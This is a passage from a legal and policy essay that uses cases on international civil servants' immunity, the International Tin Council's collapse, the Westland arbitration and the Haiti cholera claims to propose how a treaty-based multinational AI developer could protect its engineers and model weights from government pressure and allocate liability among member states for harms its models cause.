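A decade later the Court applied the principle to a Malaysian lawyer, Param Cumaraswamy, whom the UN had appointed to report on the independence of judges. He criticised Malaysian justice in a magazine interview in 1995, and companies in Malaysia sued him for a total of about $112 million. The Secretary-General found that he had spoken as part of his mission, but Malaysia's government did not properly inform the courts of this finding, and the courts let the suits continue. In 1999 the Court held by fourteen votes to one that he was immune from the suits. It also held that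 Malaysia's courts should have decided the question at the start, and that Malaysia had to protect him from any costs they imposed. Malaysia was bound to accept the opinion, but by then Cumaraswamy had spent more than three years defending himself.

Immunity does not cover private acts, so a government can prosecute an official for tax fraud or theft. It does not oblige a state to renew an official's passport, and it gives relatives at home little practical protection. Former officials keep immunity for their official acts, but a home state that wants to punish them can usually charge them with something else.

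A United Nations study of how Article 100 worked from 1985 to 1988 records other forms of pressure. Governments charged their nationals on the UN staff exit taxes or work permit fees, which the Secretary-General considered an attempt to take part of the employees' salaries. In 1987 one state wanted to conscript a UN employee at the regional commission for western Asia. The 1946 convention exempts UN officials from national service, but the commission's headquarters agreement did not give this exemption to citizens of the host state, so the UN's lawyers concluded that they had no legal ground to object. CERN's agreement similarly leaves its Swiss staff liable for military service.

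### Officials whose governments wanted them back

Some governments lend ("second") officials to an international organisation for a fixed time and expect them to return. In 1980 the International Labour Organisation's tribunal decided the case of Rosescu, a Romanian at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Romania had opposed extending his contract, and the agency let it end. The tribunal held that the director general had misused his authority by following the government's wish instead of deciding what was in the agency's interest.

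Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN, was less successful. He sought asylum in the United States in 1983 and resigned from his government post, and the UN barred him from its headquarters. When his contract ended that December, the Secretary-General did not offer him a permanent job. The UN tribunal found no proof that the Secretary-General had given in to Moscow, and in 1987 the International Court left that decision in place. Three judges dissented, believing the Secretary-General had not genuinely considered him. The Court rejected the tribunal's remark that people who break with their country no longer qualify for UN work. That had been the opinion of some delegates in 1953, during the argument over the American dismissals.

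The results depended heavily on evidence, so an organisation's head who writes that a government objected may lose a case they might have won by giving no reason. A developer should therefore have to give written reasons whenever it does not renew a seconded engineer's contract, and to disclose any contact with the government about the decision.

Meng Hongwei was both Interpol's president and a vice-minister of public security in China when he flew from France to China in September 2018 and disappeared. On 7 October China announced that it was investigating him, and Interpol received and accepted his resignation the same day. A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. He may have been guilty, but Interpol had no way of knowing whether he had resigned freely. An international AI developer could refuse to accept a resignation from someone in custody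 until its own representative had spoken to them in private.

### One engineer, several governments

Suppose nine states run an AI developer in the Netherlands, and one of its engineers can open the store that holds the model weights if a colleague approves. Her government asks her for a copy, and when she refuses, it tells her to stop work. If her government is one of the nine, both demands would breach a treaty with a clause like Article 100 of the UN Charter, but what it can do to her depends on her nationality and on how the developer hired her.

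If a staff member is on loan from a national laboratory, her government can recall her. The developer could offer her a direct contract, but she might lose her post and pension at home. The government would not obtain the weights by recalling her, but it could question her about how the developer trained the model.

If she is Chinese, Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. The law makes no exception for citizens abroad or for international staff. It also requires agencies to act lawfully and respect individual rights, which some people cite when arguing that foreigners exaggerate its effect, but she has no independent court in which to test a request. If she agreed to hand over the weights, that would not be an official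 act, so immunity would not protect her from prosecution in the Netherlands. If she refused, her refusal would arguably be official, since guarding the weights is her job, but that would help her only if China had accepted the developer's immunities and its courts applied them.

If she is American, her government is more likely to demand that she stop work. US export rules require Americans, wherever they live, to have a licence for certain kinds of help to foreign projects. In October 2022 the United States extended these rules to cover support for advanced chip production in China, and companies withdrew American staff within days. The developer could lose its American engineers as quickly under a similar rule for training advanced models. If the United States were a member, she could argue under its 1945 Act that her work was official and that no court could try her for it, but few people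 would risk up to 20 years in prison to test this. In January 2025 the United States also put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control, but in May it announced that it would drop the rule. Such a control could make it a crime for her to send weights from an American site to the developer's own site in the Netherlands.

If she once held an American security clearance, she promised never to disclose classified information. That promise does not require her to hand over the weights, but her government could allege that the developer was using secrets she had learned while working for the United States. In 1980 the US Supreme Court let the government take a former intelligence officer's earnings from a book he had published without permission, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. The government could also withdraw her clearance,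 which would keep her out of many jobs at home. American judges rarely review such decisions.

Any government can also cancel the passport of a national on the developer's staff, question her parents or arrest her when she visits, all without a special law. The arrest could be for something unrelated to the developer, as in Meng's case.

### What would protect her

Access rules would protect the weights better than any immunity would. If twelve people hold keys and any three can approve a copy, a government with three nationals among the twelve could order them to approve one. If the three had to come from different countries, that government would also have to persuade or bribe two foreigners. Engineers should also lose their access before they travel home and regain it only after they return, so that arresting them would not give a government immediate access to the weights.

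The developer should require staff to report any approach from a government, and promise that reporting will not harm their pay or chances of promotion. It could then move an engineer who reports one to less sensitive work. But this would let a government sideline any engineer just by approaching her, so the developer should return her to her post once it has dealt with the risk, and treat repeated approaches as a breach by that member state.

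The treaty should forbid members from ordering staff to disclose information or stop work, and from punishing those who refuse by cancelling a passport or clearance. It should require members to put this into national law, because American judges decided Ozonoff and Hinton on constitutional grounds alone. It could also have an arbitrator suspend access to the models for any member that broke the rule. Similarly, in 1987 the heads of UN agencies agreed that the Secretary-General should ask them to suspend all but humanitarian work in a country that unlawfully held an official and prevented the UN from helping. A threat to withhold AI models could work better because it would hurt the government directly.

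The host state can offer residence permits to the engineer and her close family when she is hired, instead of waiting until she is in trouble. It should also promise not to extradite her for official acts. These protections would help little if her parents cannot leave their country.

An independent tribunal whose awards are final, like the UN's, would discourage the developer's managers from giving in to a member government. The founders should pay several years' salaries into a compensation fund at the start, so that no member could revive the 1953 dispute over paying awards. The tribunal should also be able to require reinstatement unless an independent panel finds a real security risk.

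Finally, the developer needs to check its staff, because the risk of espionage would be far greater than at the UN of the 1950s, which had few secrets worth stealing. Under the American programme, a government judged whether staff were loyal to it, using vague criteria and partly in secret. An AI developer could avoid these problems by running its own checks. It could still accept information from governments, provided that candidates could answer the substance of any accusation and the developer made the decision. This rule would lead some governments to withhold their best evidence, and the developer would occasionally hire someone it should have rejected. Requiring several nationalities to approve each copy would limit the damage such a person could do.

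## The collapse of the International Tin Council: who pays an organisation's debts and harms?

The UN paid the Americans who won their cases against it in 1953 because it had the money and the International Court of Justice held that it had to. The International Tin Council, a treaty body in London, ran out of money in October 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal brokers. Its members, which included Japan, Canada and most of western Europe, denied that they were liable for its debts.

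### How a treaty body went broke

Producers and consumers of tin began running the Council in 1956 to keep the price steady. Its sixth agreement, which took effect in 1982, had 22 states and the European Community as members. The Council set a floor and a ceiling price. An official called the buffer stock manager bought tin when the price fell towards the floor and sold it when the price rose. If his buying was not enough, the producing members cut their exports.

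The method depended on good years following bad ones, which did not happen in the early 1980s. Mallory's *Conduct Unbecoming* (1990) describes how producing members cut exports by almost 40% while Brazil, which had not joined, sold much more. The manager had to keep buying. Going by figures a minister gave in UK Parliament (1985), members initially contributed cash and tin worth about £139 million. The manager borrowed the rest from banks, with the tin as security, and bought more through contracts for later delivery. Keeping the price up also kept up the value of his security, so the Council looked solvent for as long as it kept buying.

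A change in exchange rates ended this. The floor price was in Malaysian ringgits, which followed the US dollar, but the loans were in pounds. When the pound recovered in the spring of 1985, the tin was worth less in pounds and the banks wanted more of it as security. In May the chairman warned members that the Council might become insolvent. A lower floor price would have helped, but Malaysia alone had enough votes to block one. On 24 October the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say he had no money left.

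The Council's auditors put its gross liabilities at £897 million, a third owed to 16 financial institutions and the rest to brokers. Against these liabilities it had tin equal to eight months of world consumption, including tin it had promised to buy. Nobody could sell that much at the old price, and by the following March the price had more than halved. The creditors proposed a new company to sell the tin slowly, with £270 million from governments, brokers and banks. Britain was willing to pay its share of the liabilities, as a minister confirmed in UK Parliament (1986). But Indonesia and Thailand rejected the plan, although it would have cost Indonesia only £15 million.

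### No bankruptcy court

Britain had given the Council immunity from suit and execution, except where the Council waived it or a creditor was enforcing an arbitration award. Several brokers had arbitration clauses in their contracts and won easily because the Council had no defence, but collecting the awards was harder. Three creditors who moved early settled for most of the tin that was still free of other claims, and later creditors found nothing to collect.

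When a company fails, a liquidator normally divides what is left among all its creditors and can pursue people who owe it money. The creditors asked the English High Court to wind up the Council. The judge refused, because the Council was not a company and the statute on winding up did not cover it. An application for a receiver to demand contributions from the members also failed, because the Council's rights against them depended on a treaty that was not part of English law.

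Unlike the Council, an AI developer with the same immunity clause could lose its most valuable asset, its model weights, to creditors. If it failed to pay for a shipment of chips and the supplier won an arbitration award, the award would lift its immunity from execution. The rule on archives might still protect the weights, but the treaty should settle the point by letting creditors take cash, income and perhaps hardware, and never a model.

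### The creditors sue the members

The Council had run out of money, so its creditors sued its members in London. On 26 October 1989, in *J.H. Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry*, the House of Lords unanimously rejected every argument the creditors made for holding the members liable for the Council's debts.

One argument was that the members were the real parties to the contracts, because "International Tin Council" was only a collective name, like the name of an unincorporated club. But a British order of 1972 had given the Council "the capacities of a body corporate". The House of Lords held that this made the Council a separate legal person in English law, and that the brokers had contracted only with it. The Court of Appeal had reached the same result from international law.

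The creditors argued that the member states were liable alongside the Council, or if it failed to pay. Some legal systems have bodies that work this way. A Scottish partnership, for example, is a legal person, but its partners must pay its debts if it does not. The Lords found nothing in the British order that made the members guarantors. The creditors also argued that international law makes member states liable for an organisation's debts unless its treaty clearly excludes this. Lord Templeman saw "no plausible evidence" of such a rule, and thought that an English court could not enforce it even if it existed.

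The creditors argued that the Council had contracted as its members' agent. An agent can sign in its own name and still bind the person it works for, but only with that person's authority. As evidence of that authority, the creditors relied on the Sixth Tin Agreement. Parliament had never made that treaty part of English law, so they could not derive rights from it, and it did not describe an agency anyway. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Kerr had compared the members to shareholders, who own a company without being parties to its contracts.

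The legal personality that let the UN claim damages for Bernadotte's murder therefore also has a disadvantage for outsiders. An organisation that can hold its own rights also has its own debts, and its members are not automatically liable for them.

The creditors had a reasonable argument that the member states should pay. Shareholders get limited liability in exchange for their company publishing accounts and submitting to insolvency law. The Council published no current figures on its trading, and gave even its members edited reports, months late. Earlier agreements that allowed it to borrow had said that no member was liable for this borrowing without that member's consent, but the sixth agreement left this out. One of the three Court of Appeal judges, Lord Justice Nourse, would have made the members pay. All three thought the members had at least a moral duty to pay.

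But the lenders were professionals who could have asked for guarantees in advance. Mallory points out that the banks took security worth 125% of their loans, which lenders do not usually demand from rich governments, and asked for guarantees only after the crash. The Bank of England had warned the exchange in February 1984 not to assume any government would step in.

The creditors settled in December 1989 for £182.5 million, about 40% of their claims by Mallory's estimate, and no member admitted liability. UK Parliament (1990) puts Britain's contribution at no more than £31.79 million. Britain and Japan paid more than their proportionate shares to close the gap.

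### Westland: the opposite answer, for a while

Five years before the Lords' judgment, arbitrators in Geneva had reached the opposite conclusion. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates created the Arab Organisation for Industrialisation in 1975 to build up an arms industry. The organisation formed a joint company with the British manufacturer Westland to produce at least 250 Lynx helicopters. After Egypt's peace with Israel in 1979, the other three states abandoned the organisation, and the helicopter project collapsed. Westland began arbitration against the organisation, the joint company and all four states.

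According to its abstract, *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organization for Industrialization* (2016) concerns the first case in which an arbitral tribunal had to decide whether states might be responsible for an organisation's wrongs. In an interim award of 5 March 1984, the arbitrators in Geneva held that they were, because the founding treaty did not exclude the states' liability and people who go into business together normally answer for the business's debts. The London courts treated the silence of the Tin Council's treaty as counting against its creditors.

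Egypt challenged the award in the Swiss courts and won. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's decision of 19 July 1988, the subject of *Arab Organization for Industrialization and others v Westland Helicopters Ltd* (2016), treated the organisation as independent of its founders, so its signature on an arbitration clause did not oblige Egypt to arbitrate. The other three states had not challenged the award and remained in the arbitration. In 1991 the arbitrators held them liable if the organisation did not pay, but on narrower grounds. The arbitrators relied on the special circumstances, in particular the states' constant support for the organisation, which had encouraged outsiders to trust that it could meet its commitments.

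The final award was £385 million, more than twice Westland's market value (Fagan, 1993, *Westland triumphs in pounds 400m battle*). The states contested it. A year later Westland's new owner, GKN, accepted £190 million to stay on good terms with the Gulf governments, according to *Westland ends 15-year row* (Hotten, 1994). Creditors of both the Tin Council and the Arab organisation ended up with half their money or less, even though the Tin Council's creditors had lost their legal case and Westland had mostly won.

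Egypt had meanwhile kept the organisation's factories and continued it under Egyptian law. When Westland tried to collect from accounts at six London banks, the Egyptian body intervened and claimed to be the same organisation. According to the summary of *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organisation for Industrialisation*, the English judge held that an English court could not decide the Egyptian body's arguments. A host state that had taken over an AI developer's site might likewise claim to be the developer and seek its bank accounts and models, so the founding treaty should rule out any successor the members have not approved.

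### The rule of 2011 and its exceptions

The International Law Commission's articles, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011), mostly follow the London judges. An organisation is responsible for its own breaches of international law. Its members are not responsible merely because they are members, and voting for a decision under the organisation's rules does not normally change this. The articles are not a treaty, and the Assembly only "took note" of them, but the basic rule has wide support. They cover only breaches of international law, so they would not decide a claim by an unpaid electricity company.

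Article 61 covers a state that uses an organisation to get around its own obligations. If a member has accepted a human rights treaty that forbids it to collect its citizens' private messages in bulk, and it gets the AI developer to collect them for training, the member is responsible even if the developer never accepted the treaty. But the member must have caused the act, and the Commission's commentary reads the article as implying an intention to avoid the obligation. A member that voted to release a model which then did unexpected harm would not be responsible under this article.

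Under Article 62, a member state is responsible for an organisation's wrongful act if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. The commentary cites the 1991 Westland award as an example of reliance. It also notes a suggestion that a small membership may be relevant, which would make the members of a nine-member developer somewhat more exposed than those of a UN agency, though there is no presumption either way. Victims normally have to seek redress from the organisation before turning to a member responsible under this article.

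Article 40 is the least useful provision for victims, although it sounds the most helpful. It requires members to give an organisation the means to pay compensation, but only as far as "the rules of the organization" provide for this. If the founders wrote no such rule, as at the Tin Council, the members owe nothing under Article 40.

### Satellites: members who must pay

States have accepted a much stricter rule for damage by space objects. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object must pay for the damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, and the victims do not have to prove fault. The convention sets no upper limit on compensation.

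Article XXII extends these rules to an international organisation that launches satellites, if the organisation formally accepts them and most of its members are parties to the convention and to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The European Space Agency has done so. The organisation and those members that are parties to the convention are then jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can demand the whole sum from any one of them. The claimant must first go to the organisation, and may turn to the members only if the organisation has not paid, within six months, compensation that has been agreed or determined to be due.

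This suits satellites because the person under a falling one had no part in the launch and no chance to bargain over the risk, whereas the banks that lent to the Tin Council did. Most people whom an AI model might harm would be in the same position as the person under the satellite. Proving the cause would be harder, though, because debris can usually be matched to a launch, while a cyberattack might involve a model, a criminal and a hospital that had neglected its software. The convention's procedure is also weaker than its liability rule, since only states can bring claims, not the injured people themselves, and a claims commission's decision binds the parties only if they have agreed that it will.

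### Cholera in Haiti

The UN never accepted a comparable rule for its peacekeepers. In 2010, after an earthquake, it moved soldiers from Nepal, where cholera was spreading, to a base in Haiti. The base discharged raw sewage that reached a river people used for water. The epidemic that followed made hundreds of thousands of people ill and, according to Quimbee's *Georges v. United Nations*, killed more than 10,000.

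Section 29 of the 1946 convention requires the UN to provide a way of settling private claims against it. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody ever set one up. About 5,000 victims applied to the UN directly in 2011. Some fifteen months later, the UN replied that their claims were "not receivable" because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters, even though the claims were about sewage.

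The victims then sued in New York. They mainly argued that immunity depended on the duty to settle claims, so an organisation that had failed in that duty could not claim immunity. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Georges v. United Nations* on 18 August 2016. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) explains that the convention names one exception to immunity, express waiver, and the judges took this to exclude any others. This reading of the text is probably right, since the drafters could easily have made immunity conditional on Section 29 and did not. It also means that no one can enforce the duty to settle claims in court. Another group of victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity by accepting liability in earlier documents, and American courts dismissed that case too.

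The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised in December 2016 for the UN's response and announced a $400 million plan, part of it to help victims. The plan relied on voluntary contributions from governments, which gave only a small part of the sum.

Money probably explains some of the UN's resistance. Its General Assembly had capped compensation for an injury or death caused by peacekeepers at $50,000 a person. At that rate, 10,000 deaths would have cost $500 million, not counting any payments to survivors. The UN depends on yearly contributions and has no such reserve, so its members would have had to vote to provide the money.

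### A $40 billion accident

An AI developer could do damage on a larger scale. Suppose nine states run one on $10 billion a year, nearly all of which goes on chips, electricity and salaries. State A pays 40% of the budget, B 20%, C 10%, and six small members 5% each. The developer releases a model with a flaw in its safeguards. Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals and payment systems in a dozen countries, most of them not members. Arbitrators assess the developer's share of the damage at $40 billion. Its reserves and insurance come to $4 billion, leaving $36 billion unpaid.

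| Rule | Victims receive if all members pay what they owe | Victims receive if A refuses | Cost to each small member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No member liability | $4 billion | $4 billion | Nothing |
| Liability by share | $40 billion | $25.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Joint and several liability | $40 billion | $40 billion | $1.8 billion, or $3 billion if A refuses |

Under today's general rule, members are not liable, and a clinic that lost $200,000 gets $20,000. A customer might overcome the developer's immunity under the commercial exception in American law, but a judgment against the developer alone would not increase the $4 billion.

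If each member is liable only for its share, A owes $14.4 billion, B $7.2 billion, C $3.6 billion and the small members $1.8 billion each. The clinic recovers its full claim if they all pay. If A refuses, the clinic gets $128,000.

Under joint and several liability the victims bear none of this risk. If A refuses, the other eight cover its part in proportion to their shares, so B pays $12 billion, C pays $6 billion and the small members pay $3 billion each. All eight can then try to recover the difference from A. But claimants could instead demand the full $36 billion from one small member with a reliable legal system. For New Zealand, which is on Forethought's list of founders, that would be about a seventh of a year's national output.

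### Which rule would states accept?

The usual defence of the present rule is that governments which might have to pay for an organisation's mistakes will want to control its every decision, and it will lose its independence. This is a serious concern for a health agency but a weaker one for an AI developer, whose members ought to watch it closely. The Tin Council's producing members voted to keep a floor price that helped their own mines while creditors carried much of the risk. Members of an AI developer would likewise gain from an early release, and if they owed nothing for accidents, outsiders would bear the losses from a rushed one.

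The drawback of unlimited joint liability is that small states would be liable for decisions they could not stop. Many would refuse to join, leaving fewer members to pay what the developer owes.

A compromise would be joint liability capped at, say, twice each member's share. In the example, the eight remaining members have to pay about 1.7 times their shares to cover A's refusal, so the victims still recover all their losses. The cap works less well when one member is dominant. If the nine founders in Forethought's draft divided the $36 billion in proportion to their equity, the United States would owe about 78% of it. If it refused, the others would reach their cap after paying some $16 billion, and the victims would get half of their losses. A state with that much equity should therefore deposit part of its share of the liability in advance, somewhere it cannot withdraw the money alone.

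The treaty can treat lenders and suppliers differently from victims. Lenders and suppliers choose to deal with the developer and can charge for the risk, so it would be fair to them if the treaty stated clearly that members do not owe the developer's commercial debts. This would also prevent a repeat of the arguments in London and Geneva over treaties that did not say whether members were liable.

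A promise among the members to top up the developer's budget is not enough for victims, because outsiders may be unable to enforce it. Under Article 62 a member has to accept responsibility towards the injured party, so each member should publicly declare that it does, including towards people in non-member states. Haiti's claims commission had been agreed but not set up when people began to fall ill, so the developer's claims body should have its judges, rules and first funds before the developer releases a model. It should have to hear any claim about harm done by a model.

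Members that leave should also stay liable for any model the developer trained while they were members. Otherwise a government that expected a large claim could leave to avoid it.
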